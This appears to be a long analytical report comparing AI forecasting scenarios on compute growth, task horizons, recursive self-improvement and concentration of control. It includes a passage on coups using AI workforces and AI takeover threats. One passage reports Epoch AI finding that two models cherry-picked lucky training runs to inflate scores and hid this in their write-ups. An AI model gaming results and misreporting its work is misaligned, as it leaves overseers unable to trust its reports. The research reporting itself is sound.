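Bengio and colleagues give two estimates of how much training compute can grow. In their summary, they estimate that it will grow 125-fold by 2030 without hitting hard limits, but in the main text they put the increase at roughly 3,000-fold if the current trend continues. At fivefold a year, the difference between these figures is two years of growth.

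Electricity is the most visible limit. At current growth rates, the largest training runs in 2030 would need 4 to 16 gigawatts, while OpenAI's planned Stargate data centre reaches 1.2 gigawatts and Meta's site in Louisiana should exceed 2. The American build-out is probably enough for runs of about 10 gigawatts. Chip production is also slow to expand, because a new factory takes three to five years to build. A single AI company may own 10% to 40% of the world's data-centre AI chips, so a leading developer can grow faster than the industry for a while by taking a larger share. But a company that already has 40% can increase its share by at most a factor of 2.5.

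Data could run short sooner. The public internet holds about 10^13 tokens (words or parts of words) of high-quality text, and developers already train on datasets close to that size. Video could supply a hundred to a thousand times as many tokens, though a frame carries less meaning than a paragraph. Models can also generate their own training data in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Nobody can check a business strategy that way, and errors may build up if models learn from one another's unchecked work. CFG also lists latency as a constraint, because signals need time to travel between chips and between data centres, and delays matter more as training spreads over more of them.

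Bengio and colleagues think that neither energy nor chips will stop the growth of training runs before 2030 if investment continues. Investment is therefore the limit most likely to be reached first. It is also the hardest to forecast, since investors could lose confidence within months even if every engineering problem were solved.

### Putting numbers on a plateau and a take-off

CFG turned these trends into a compute path for each of its five scenarios. Each path starts from 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, the estimated training compute of Grok 3, which CFG treats as the largest run completed in 2024. Each scenario has a yearly growth factor, but CFG slows the growth each year because power, chips, data and latency should make it harder to sustain.

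| Scenario | Starting growth factor | Yearly damping |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| Big AI (steady, moderate progress) | 3 | 0.8 |
| Diplomacy (a major AI incident slows development) | 3.25 | 0.85 |
| Arms Race (the US and China compete) | 3.25 | 0.875 |
| Take-off (AI automates AI research) | 3.5 | 0.9 |

CFG's description of the damping can be read in two ways. The damping may apply to the whole factor, so that Plateau's 2.5 becomes 1.75 in the next year, or only to the part above 1, which is the actual growth, so that 2.5 becomes 2.05. If g is the starting factor, d the damping and n the number of years since 2024, compute in year n is the previous year's compute multiplied by g × d^(n−1) on the whole-factor reading, and by 1 + (g − 1) × d^(n−1) on the growth-only reading. The results below are in units of 10^27 FLOP.

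| Year | Plateau, whole factor | Plateau, growth only | Take-off, whole factor | Take-off, growth only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 2025 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 2026 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| 2027 | 2.5 | 4.1 | 14 | 16 |
| 2028 | 2.1 | 6.2 | 37 | 45 |
| 2029 | 1.3 | 8.4 | 84 | 118 |

By 2029 Take-off has 66 times as much compute as Plateau if the damping applies to the whole factor, and 14 times as much if it applies only to the growth. The whole-factor reading seems to fit CFG's other assumptions better. It makes the largest training run shrink in 2028, the year developers stop training new large models in one of the Plateau endings. It also keeps Take-off in 2029 below 10^29 FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate of what will be feasible by 2030, which CFG uses as an upper limit. Under the growth-only reading, Take-off would exceed that limit in 2029. Neither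 calculation includes the adjustments CFG makes for events in its stories, such as an invasion of Taiwan that disrupts the chip supply.

All five starting factors are lower than the four- to fivefold yearly growth that CFG reports for the years since 2010. This caution seems right, because fivefold yearly growth from Grok 3 would reach 1.4 × 10^30 FLOP in 2029, 14 times Epoch AI's limit for 2030.

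Real training runs don't yet show which path the world is on. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues said only that the largest runs had probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP, and both paths start well above that. For 2025 the two paths differ by a factor of 1.4, which is less than the likely error in estimating a model's training compute when its developer doesn't disclose it. The factor grows to about 2.5 in 2026 and to between four and six in 2027, so public estimates may become more useful then.

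Even precise figures for compute would not be enough to determine how fast capabilities grow. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, effective compute in the Plateau scenario would still grow about 670-fold between 2024 and 2029, even on the whole-factor reading. For capabilities to level off, algorithmic progress would also have to slow down, or additional effective compute would have to stop making models more useful. CFG accepts that capability does not always grow in line with compute, and says that scenarios with gradual progress may have training runs about as large as the others.

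It therefore tracks a second quantity, the automation of AI research, using scores on a benchmark called RE-Bench. The benchmark has seven machine-learning research tasks, scored so that the starting solution gets 0 and a strong reference solution gets 1. The best model of 2024 scored 0.75. CFG adds 0.05 to 0.1 a year in its gradual scenarios and 0.2 to 0.25 in its faster ones, and expects scores to level off at around 1.7. The Take-off scenario puts the score at 1.21 in 2025, a one-year rise of 0.46, which is about double the yearly increase CFG sets for its faster scenarios. If the score then rose by 0.2 to 0.25 a year, it would reach 1.7 in 2027 or 2028.

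CFG takes a score at the benchmark's ceiling to mean that AI research has become fully autonomous. That is a lot to infer from seven tasks, because a research lab also has to decide which problems are worth working on, and a benchmark that supplies the problems can't test that ability.

### Four paths and three trajectories

Bengio and colleagues present four scenarios for AI through 2030 that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) developed. The scenarios describe what AI can do rather than the inputs used to build it.

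| Path | AI in 2030 | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly does many tasks that take people hours, but makes mistakes and needs a lot of human support | The speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off around 1960 |
| Progress slows | Works as a useful assistant that remembers, corrects itself and uses a computer, but cannot robustly learn new skills | The discovery of antibiotics, which slowed after the 1960s |
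| Progress continues | Completes many professional tasks on a computer that take people a month | Moore's law, the doubling of computing power on chips about every two years |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks and pursues broad goals on its own | DNA sequencing, which improved faster than exponentially from 2000 to 2020 |

The Government Office for Science describes three trajectories, none of which is a stall. On the slow trajectory, AI can still complete software and cybersecurity tasks that would take an experienced person days, and progress slows only after 2028 in both scenarios that follow it. On the middle trajectory, AI handles tasks of a month or longer and does much of AI research, but returns diminish because compute and good data are scarce. On the fastest, automated research sets off rapid self-improvement, and from 2029 AI can pursue goals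 over any length of time.

The two sets of scenarios differ at the upper end. The OECD's accelerated path leads to AI that works like a human remote worker. The office's middle trajectory already includes AI that can automate most of such a worker's tasks, and its take-off trajectory goes on to systems that outperform experts at nearly everything. An official who hears that progress is "accelerating" therefore needs to know which scenario the speaker means.

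The office's scenarios leave out a stall, which would be a useful test. A government that borrows heavily against expected gains from AI would want to know what happens if capabilities stay where they are. But a stall is a strong assumption, because it requires training, run-time compute and algorithms all to stop producing improvements at about the same time.

### How long a task AI can finish

Task length gives these paths a common scale. To measure it, researchers at METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, timed human experts on software and research tasks, from bug fixes that take minutes to new features that take days (Kwa et al., 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*). The researchers then gave the same tasks to AI models and worked out the task length at which each model succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon. This length is the time a person needs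 for the task, and the AI may finish much sooner.

According to Bengio and colleagues, the longest horizon grew from a few seconds in 2019 to 2.5 hours in 2025, doubling about every seven months. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher, puts Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 50 minutes. The Government Office for Science gives 12 hours for February 2026, up from about 4 minutes in March 2024. That is a doubling about every three months. At the seven-month rate, the horizon would have reached only 39 minutes. Two data points are a weak basis for a growth rate, but that can't fully explain so large a difference.

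Few employers would accept a 50% failure rate, so horizons at higher success rates matter too. If a model were equally likely to fail at every point in a task, a 50% horizon of 12 hours would correspond to an 80% horizon of just under 4 hours and a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes. Real models have done worse than this: when the 50% horizon was 2.5 hours, METR measured an 80% horizon of 20 to 30 minutes, compared with the 48 minutes this assumption predicts.

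Long horizons are also hard to measure. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less, so few of them were long enough to help establish a horizon of 12 hours. METR has since added longer tasks, but the problem remains. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warned in November that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

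The tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear goals, complete information and no colleagues to coordinate with. The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary business, because it tests AI systems on freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. That is very fast growth, but the best system still failed at about five projects in six.

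For software, the middle British trajectory, with month-long tasks by 2030, would be a slowdown from both the older and the recent trend. A month of work is about 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings above 12 hours. AI would reach month-long software tasks in the spring of 2028 at the older pace of seven months per doubling, and in early 2027 at the recent pace. But the office's trajectory refers to professional work in general, with errors so rare that people trust the results, and the freelance projects suggest that AI is much further from that.

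### When AI research speeds itself up

A feedback loop distinguishes a take-off from fast progress. The *Technical primer* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains that as AI systems improve, they can take on more of the research, which leads to better systems. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement when it no longer needs human involvement.

Such a loop doesn't have to lead to an explosion. Suppose that AI does all the research, and that it currently takes 12 months to double AI's capability. Once it has doubled, two things change. The AI works faster than before, by a factor s. But the easiest improvements have gone, so the next doubling takes more work, by a factor m. The time for the next doubling is therefore

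T(next) = T(last) × m / s.

If s is larger than m, each doubling takes less time than the one before and progress accelerates. If m is larger, progress slows down, even though AI does all the research and keeps getting better at it.

| Case | s | m | Months for four successive doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research gets harder slowly | 2 | 1.5 | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 |
| Research gets harder as fast as AI improves | 2 | 2 | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
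| Research gets harder quickly | 2 | 3 | 12, 18, 27, 40.5 |
| Research gets harder slowly, but chips are scarce | 1.4 | 1.5 | 12, 12.9, 13.8, 14.8 |

Taken literally, the top row implies infinitely many doublings within four years. No real process can double infinitely many times, so growth must run into some limit, and we cannot use the model to estimate how capable AI would be by then.

The bottom row has the same research problem as the top row but a different outcome. AI research requires experiments, which need chips. If the number of chips stays the same, doubling AI ability may yield only 1.4 times as much research, enough to turn a take-off into a gradual slowdown. More chips would raise s again. The growth of chip clusters therefore affects both the feedback loop and the size of the largest training run. Bengio and colleagues note that research and development already accounts for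 most of AI companies' spending on compute.

People can also limit how fast research goes. If AI did 80% of the work instantly and people did the other 20% at their usual speed, research would go only five times as fast. CFG defines automated AI research by a threefold speed-up, which by the same arithmetic requires AI to take over at least two thirds of the work. The Government Office for Science expects decisions to become the bottleneck in highly automated labs if AI does not learn to produce original ideas and to handle tasks whose results are hard to check.

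Nobody knows m or s for AI research as a whole, so forecasters have to guess. In a pilot study that Bengio and colleagues cite, the median AI forecasting expert gave a 20% chance that the progress of 2018 to 2024 would be repeated within two years, which is also a threefold speed-up. The median superforecaster gave an 8% chance. Estimates rose to 18%, apparently among the superforecasters, when they assumed that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects.

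### Two tests of the feedback loop

The best direct evidence so far comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at the frontier company Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, compute and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's finding that the scores of Anthropic's models on an index of capabilities have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

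These numbers are uncertain. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. The drop may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because it tunes its models less to benchmarks than others do. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

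CFG's threefold threshold applies to the research process, which is not quite what METR measured. If research is getting harder, a lab might do three times as much of it while its models improve only twice as fast. So Anthropic could be closer to the threshold than it appears from the figure of 1.9.

Whether the acceleration will compound matters even more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if it does, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) stresses that METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would rule out further acceleration. But a single doubling of the pace doesn't show that s is larger than m, because engineers switching from writing code to supervising AI would also cause a jump, and they can make that switch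 only once. METR thinks that factors other than AI contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI tested whether AI can do the part of research that people still do, which is inventing a new method and making it work. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had to invent a technique for post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model after its initial training. Epoch AI compared their techniques with SDPO, a recently published human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access. Each received 3,000 hours of computing time on an AI chip, worth thousands of dollars, and had to beat a strong existing method.

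Neither Sol nor Fable 5 found anything comparable to SDPO. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but this fell to 15% after the researchers accounted for how much it slowed training and excluded gains that broke the rules. Even that 15% seems to have come from older methods that Sol had copied. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also misrepresented their results. They repeated almost identical training runs and picked the lucky ones, and their working notes show that they knew this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A lab that used such models as researchers would need people to check everything they did, and people are already the slowest part of the process.

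Epoch AI then made the task easier. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen SDPO during training and showed signs of having memorized the details. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without saying so, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up. Fable 5 also fell short when the researchers gave it the text of the paper. So AI has difficulty implementing new ideas as well as coming up with them.

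This was a single research problem, and the models' failure does not contradict METR's findings. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Sol post-trained a smaller OpenAI model, Luna, on its own from a fairly vague prompt. The same model could thus apply known methods without help but could not invent a better one. Research can easily go twice as fast if AI takes over the routine work while people supply the ideas, but a take-off would require AI to supply the ideas as well.

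### Which paths fit the evidence of late 2026

A stall now looks unlikely. In the OECD's stall scenario, AI in 2030 can do tasks that take people hours but is not fully reliable, which is a fair description of the models of early 2026. Progress would have to stop almost immediately for that scenario to come true, and none of these measurements show it slowing.

A slowdown is easier to imagine. In the British scenarios, it comes after 2028 and results from scarce compute, a lack of specialised data and the limits of current model designs. Fast progress in 2026 is weak evidence against a slowdown that may come two years later, especially if it is caused by investors losing confidence. In at least one ending of CFG's Plateau scenario, a very large training run in 2027 brings disappointing returns. Developers should know within about a year whether this prediction is correct.

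The evidence suggests that near-term progress will be at least as fast as on the OECD's "continues" path. Time horizons have grown faster than their long-run trend, the success rate on freelance projects has risen more than sixfold in nine months, and Anthropic's models are probably improving faster than before. Mowshowitz reads METR's estimate as several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*, a scenario that ends in a take-off.

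Anthropic's acceleration would fit the early stages of a take-off, but it would also fit a one-time speed-up of routine work, followed by shortages of chips and good ideas. It therefore does not show that a take-off is the most likely outcome. The second course would lead to something like the middle British trajectory, in which AI does much of the research but returns still diminish. The only way to tell the two apart is to see whether the next generations of models speed up research by more than the growing difficulty of the remaining problems slows it down. So far there has been about one year of acceleration to judge from.

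## How scenarios represent who controls AI

In Transformation Economy, one of the Government Office for Science's five scenarios for 2030, two American companies build the leading AI systems and have nearly all of the market. AI is still affordable for most purposes, and an AI system costs much less than a person doing the same job. Access to AI is quite equal in this scenario, although its development is close to a monopoly. The office gives the scenario 1 out of 5 for distribution, the lowest possible score.

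### Five kinds of control

Control of AI can take five forms, and the same people rarely have all five: building the most capable models, owning the chips and data centres they run on, having the power to govern or seize them, being free to use them, and giving orders inside the company or government that has them.

Most leading developers don't own their chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI rents nearly all of its computing power, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents from Amazon and from Google, which is also its competitor. Amazon and Microsoft own huge numbers of chips, but their AI labs seem to be well behind those of Google and Meta.

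Governments have power over whatever is on their territory. They can regulate or take over a company headquartered there, and cut off the electricity to a data centre even if its owner is foreign. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) points out that one Taiwanese company makes most of the chips in American AI data centres. Taiwan therefore matters a great deal to AI even though it has no frontier developer. Companies also have some power over governments. The Centre for Future Generations notes that large technology companies have repeatedly threatened to withdraw their services from entire regions as a negotiating tactic.

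The British Take-Off scenario treats access to AI separately from its price. The US government and the leading American companies form a partnership that controls the best systems. The government uses them first, its allies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) get limited access several months later, and the public waits several months more. Publicly available systems are about six months behind the frontier but fairly cheap.

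Take-Off scores 2 for distribution, one point more than Transformation Economy, even though a single partnership in Take-Off directs millions of AI workers and makes the most important decisions about military procurement. The office doesn't explain the difference, which may be due to China being close behind. Anyone who worried mainly about a small group seizing power would probably rank the two scenarios the other way round. Neither the British axes nor CFG's nine factors cover who gives the orders inside an organisation.

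### Where the definitions draw the line

CFG defines a clear front-runner as one with a lead of at least a year, a narrow American lead over China as one of less than a year, and a powerful open-weight model as one above 10^27 FLOP.

The Government Office for Science uses a five-point scale. At 1, a few companies and countries monopolise frontier development, closed models far outperform open ones, and high costs and restricted releases keep the public from using the best systems. At 5, many companies and countries compete, open models are about as good as closed ones, and everyone can afford the best systems.

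Like the office's 2023 axis, this scale combines factors that can vary independently, so Transformation Economy can have low prices and still get the lowest score. Open Frontier has a similar problem at the other end of the scale. It scores 5 because American, European and Chinese developers compete and open models have nearly caught up. But Chinese systems are the default outside the US and Europe, and China sets the standards in most regions, so a government in one of those regions might not consider power widely distributed.

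CFG's threshold for open-weight models is easier to check, but it already looks out of date. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released by the Chinese company Moonshot in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about 170 times less than the threshold. It scored 148.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Grok 4, a closed American model from July 2025, scored 147.4 after a training run of perhaps 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The difference in scores is well within the margin of error, and the compute figure for Grok 4 is speculative, but Kimi K2.5 seems to have matched Grok 4 with roughly a hundredth of the compute. Yet by CFG's definition, there was still no powerful open-weight model in January 2026. A threshold based on capability, or on months behind the frontier, would have stayed useful for longer.

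### Shares of compute

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of each company's market share. Squaring makes large companies count for much more than small ones. A monopoly scores 1, and a market with thousands of tiny companies scores almost 0. The table applies the index to the computing power that five American developers used at the end of 2025, as estimated in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Computing power is given in units of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

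| Developer | H100 equivalents | Share of the five | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28.4% | 0.081 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 25.8% | 0.067 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19.4% | 0.038 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 16.3% | 0.026 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 10.0% | 0.010 |
| Total | 6,127,000 | 100% | 0.222 |

Five companies of equal size would score 0.2, and two would score 0.5, so this group is much closer to an even five-way split than to Transformation Economy. Still, the 2023 American merger guidelines treat any market above 0.18 as highly concentrated. The estimates are too rough to tell whether Google DeepMind or OpenAI was ahead, since Google DeepMind could have had anything from 1 million to 2.5 million H100 equivalents. But the index stays between 0.22 and 0.25 across that range.

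The choice of market makes a much bigger difference. Epoch AI calculates that the leading developers use less than half of the world's AI compute. Stanford HAI puts the total at 17.1 million H100 equivalents. If that total is for roughly the same date, the five developers have 36% of it, and their contribution to the index falls from 0.222 to 0.028. The remaining chips do other jobs, such as recommending videos and choosing advertisements, but their owners could switch many of them to frontier AI.

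Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use, and is becoming more so. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google alone has about a quarter of all the AI compute sold since 2022, and that about three quarters of Google's share comes from chips it designed. Nvidia supplies over 60% of all AI compute in Stanford HAI's figures, but has 92% of the market for graphics processors in the British figures. Both can be true because the first figure includes Google's chips, which are not graphics processors.

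Estimates for countries differ even more. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's newsletter, gives the US 75% of frontier AI compute, China 15% and the EU less than 5%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies at just over 5% of global AI compute, and falling. Epoch AI leaves out smuggled chips, and the two totals don't cover quite the same hardware, so planners have to choose a definition before they can estimate China's share. Europe's position is clearer. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that the whole continent will have about 2 gigawatts of AI data centres at the end of 2026, roughly what OpenAI alone used a year earlier.

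### Lags in months

Compute is only an input, so analysts also measure how many months one group's models are behind another's. This lag is hard to measure because developers release models at irregular intervals and two models seldom have exactly the same score. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 describes measuring it from the frontier model just above the follower's score, from the one just below, or from a smooth line through the frontier.

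Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, was about five, seven or eight months behind, depending on the method. It scored 151.6 on the ECI when it came out on 20 April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, and OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, more than eight months earlier. A straight line between those two scores reaches 151.6 in late September, which gives a lag of just under seven months.

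A lag of this kind also doesn't measure the distance to the current frontier. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another index, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, when the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had already reached 60.

The table below collects recent estimates. Caixin Global (2026) reports Stanford's figure for the gap between the US and China, and *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports one from Bloomberg Intelligence. The October figure comes from *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in China Daily, a state media outlet. For open models, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists results in several fields, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports an estimate from Britain's AI Security Institute.

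| Gap | Source | Period | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| China behind the US | Epoch AI | since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| China behind the US | Stanford, in Caixin Global | March 2026 | 2.7% |
| China behind the US | Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | 6% (10–15% over the previous year) |
| China behind the US | China Daily | October 2026 | about 3% |
| Open behind closed, overall | Epoch AI | 2025 | 3 months |
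| Open behind closed, overall | Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Open behind closed, hacking and cyber defence | AI Security Institute, in Semafor | August 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Open behind closed, visual reasoning | Epoch AI | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Open behind closed, hacking and cyber defence | Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The percentages mean very little by themselves because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Epoch AI set the scale by fixing one model at 130 and another at 150. The average gap of 8 points between open and closed models in 2026 is about 5% of a frontier score of 159, but if 100 were subtracted from every score, the same gap would be 14%. Months are a better unit, but they also depend on the method. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has recently advanced by 14 points a year, and at that pace 8 points would take about seven months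 rather than four.

In answer to CFG's question about the US and China, all of these gaps are short enough to call the American lead narrow, although it wasn't narrow at its widest, 14 months. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 has been American. No developer is clearly ahead either. In spring 2026, the best models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were all within about four points of each other on the ECI, or less than four months of progress. By November, Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counted three American leaders and dozens of strong Chinese labs.

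It is disputed whether the US–China AI gap is narrowing or widening. The gap is at a record low in 2026 according to several indices, but Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that it could grow to as much as nine months. An expert quoted in *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) calls the gap "narrow and fragile", which fits both views.

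Public scores probably make followers look closer than they are. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more robust and more useful than open ones with similar scores. Outsiders also can't measure a model that a company hasn't announced. If the leading developer kept each model to itself for six months, as in Take-Off, a rival that seemed four months behind would be ten months behind.

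### What concentrates control

The most obvious barrier is the cost of training. A single run can cost a billion dollars or more, and that is only part of what a developer spends. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, and its computing power grew 17-fold in the two years before that. Only companies with enormous revenues or very patient investors can keep up. Revenue helps the leaders stay ahead because it pays for the compute that makes the next model better. In Transformation Economy, some competitors collapse after losing their customers to the two leaders. But serving users takes compute away from research, and it used about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025.

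US export controls bar China from buying the most advanced chips and the machines that make them. Huawei is China's main alternative supplier, but Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that it will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. That share could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't buy foreign memory chips. Some chips still get through the controls. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling.

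Data could become another barrier. Copyright holders are suing AI developers, and if courts restrict access to good data, the richest companies will be best able to pay for it. Safety can also be a reason to concentrate control. A developer may withhold a dangerous model to protect the public, and will then be the only one able to use it. A lead of the same length gives a developer a larger advantage when progress is fast.

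### What spreads control

A company that comes second benefits from knowing that something works. Methods also spread when researchers publish papers or change jobs. Developers can also use distillation, training a model on the answers of a better one, which saves them much of the original developer's trial and error. But distillation requires access to the better model, and its owner can close suspicious accounts. Ahmed names export controls and a crackdown on distillation as reasons Chinese models may fall further behind. If that happens, the narrow gap of mid-2026 will have depended partly on American models.

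Falling prices make AI available to more people. The venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) calculated in July that the median open-weight frontier model cost about 15% less to use than GPT-5.2, and the cheapest about 90% less. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year.

The best open-weight models are too big for most people to run on their own computers. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, the memory of about eighteen H100 chips. Anyone may download Kimi K3, but most people would have to rent a computer to run it, often from one of the companies that own most of the world's chips. Open weights therefore give independence mainly to governments, universities and firms with their own servers.

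Developers can also stop releasing their weights, as they do in Take-Off. Some companies known for open models already keep their stronger ones closed. Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through their developers' own interfaces. Interconnects expects Chinese open-weight labs to be the first to have trouble raising money, perhaps by late 2026, with effects on their models three to nine months later. Gul's dozens of labs offer some protection, because many would remain if one or two failed.

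Government policy can spread control of AI or concentrate it. The American AI Action Plan encourages open-weight releases. European data centre capacity could reach almost 21 gigawatts by 2031, about ten times as much as in 2026, if most announced projects go ahead. More than a third of that capacity would be in France. But a national programme can end with one state-run developer, as China's does in the Take-Off scenario.

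### How a small group could seize power

Suppose a president or chief executive wants to take over a country illegally. Today that person needs help from soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom might refuse or talk to a journalist. If a plot needs 200 people and each independently has a 2% chance of exposing it, it stays secret less than 2% of the time (0.98^200). If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, it stays secret 82% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show why it matters whether AI can replace people who might refuse to help or expose the plot.

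The Centre for Future Generations fears that developers could build AI workforces with "singular loyalty", which might make coups possible even in established democracies. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) call this "human takeover" by whoever controls superintelligence, and list it alongside the better-known danger that AI itself takes over.

Solving the alignment problem would not prevent such a coup, because a system perfectly aligned with a developer who wants to seize power will help that developer do it. Developers could train AI to refuse illegal orders no matter who gives them, but someone who controls the training can remove that refusal. Preventing this would require that outsiders can inspect the training and that no single person can change it.

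A coup also requires physical force. AI that works only on computers cannot arrest anyone, so a coup would still need police officers or soldiers who obey. This is a serious obstacle for now, but it may not be permanent. In Take-Off, some states are developing swarms of drones that can fight together without human intervention.

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), Mengesha, Collins and colleagues collected scenarios for four threats: concentration of power, loss of control over AI, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each scenario, they judged which government capabilities would help and whether officials could use them in time without special preparation. Existing institutions seemed able to handle parts of the biological and cyber scenarios, but much less of the scenarios about concentrated power and loss of control. This evidence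 is weak because the researchers themselves rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. In one scenario about concentrated power, none of the rated capabilities was indispensable. The researchers suggest that their list of capabilities may be incomplete, or that the problem may not call for an emergency response. Power that builds up slowly may never cause a crisis that prompts a government to act.

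### Whether concentration or proliferation is more dangerous

People who worry most about proliferation have the more concrete evidence. Firefox's developers publish the code of security fixes before users receive the update. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, could turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. The victim would only have to click once. Users can strip the safeguards from an open model, and its developer cannot withdraw it. A lag of six months behind closed models gives defenders some time to prepare, but only if they know what is coming and use that time. A crowded race would also remove the extra time for safety work that a long lead could give.

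The other side answers that openness helps defenders too. Independent researchers can examine an open model's parameters and test it thoroughly, which is harder with a closed one. A long lead makes the world safer only if the leader spends the time on safety, and nobody can force a company or government without rivals to do so. The other side also argues that a society can usually recover from a cyberattack because its courts, press and elections still function afterwards, whereas a group that seized power with AI could disable those institutions. This argument is weaker for biological weapons, because deaths from an engineered pandemic would be just as irreversible.

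Much of the disagreement is about whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and whether anyone could restrain the leader. The answers may differ by field. Software makers can repair a flaw within days, so open models that are good at finding flaws might eventually do more good than harm. A population exposed to a new virus can't be protected that quickly, which is a strong reason to keep models with dangerous biological skills closed.

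A single axis from monopoly to open competition also makes the choice look starker than it is. MacAskill and Moorhouse want data centres and the chip supply chain spread across democratic countries, and frontier AI available to many parties within and between them. This doesn't require publishing the weights of the most dangerous models. Several developers could offer those models through interfaces that let the developers block misuse, and no single developer could cut everyone off. This would still depend on the developers not acting together and on their governments letting foreigners use the models. It would probably score about 3 on the British scale, the same as Slow Burn, although in Slow Burn the open models are close behind and anyone can remove their safeguards.

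## What futures result when speed and control are combined

All five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) start with the AI industry of mid-2025 and run into the late 2020s or early 2030s. CFG calls progress fast if automated research drives AI towards autonomous, general-purpose agents, and gradual if progress levels off and leaves narrower systems. Development is centralised if one actor dominates and decentralised if several compete. Özcan and colleagues plot the scenarios on these axes only approximately, so it helps to check each scenario's position against its events.

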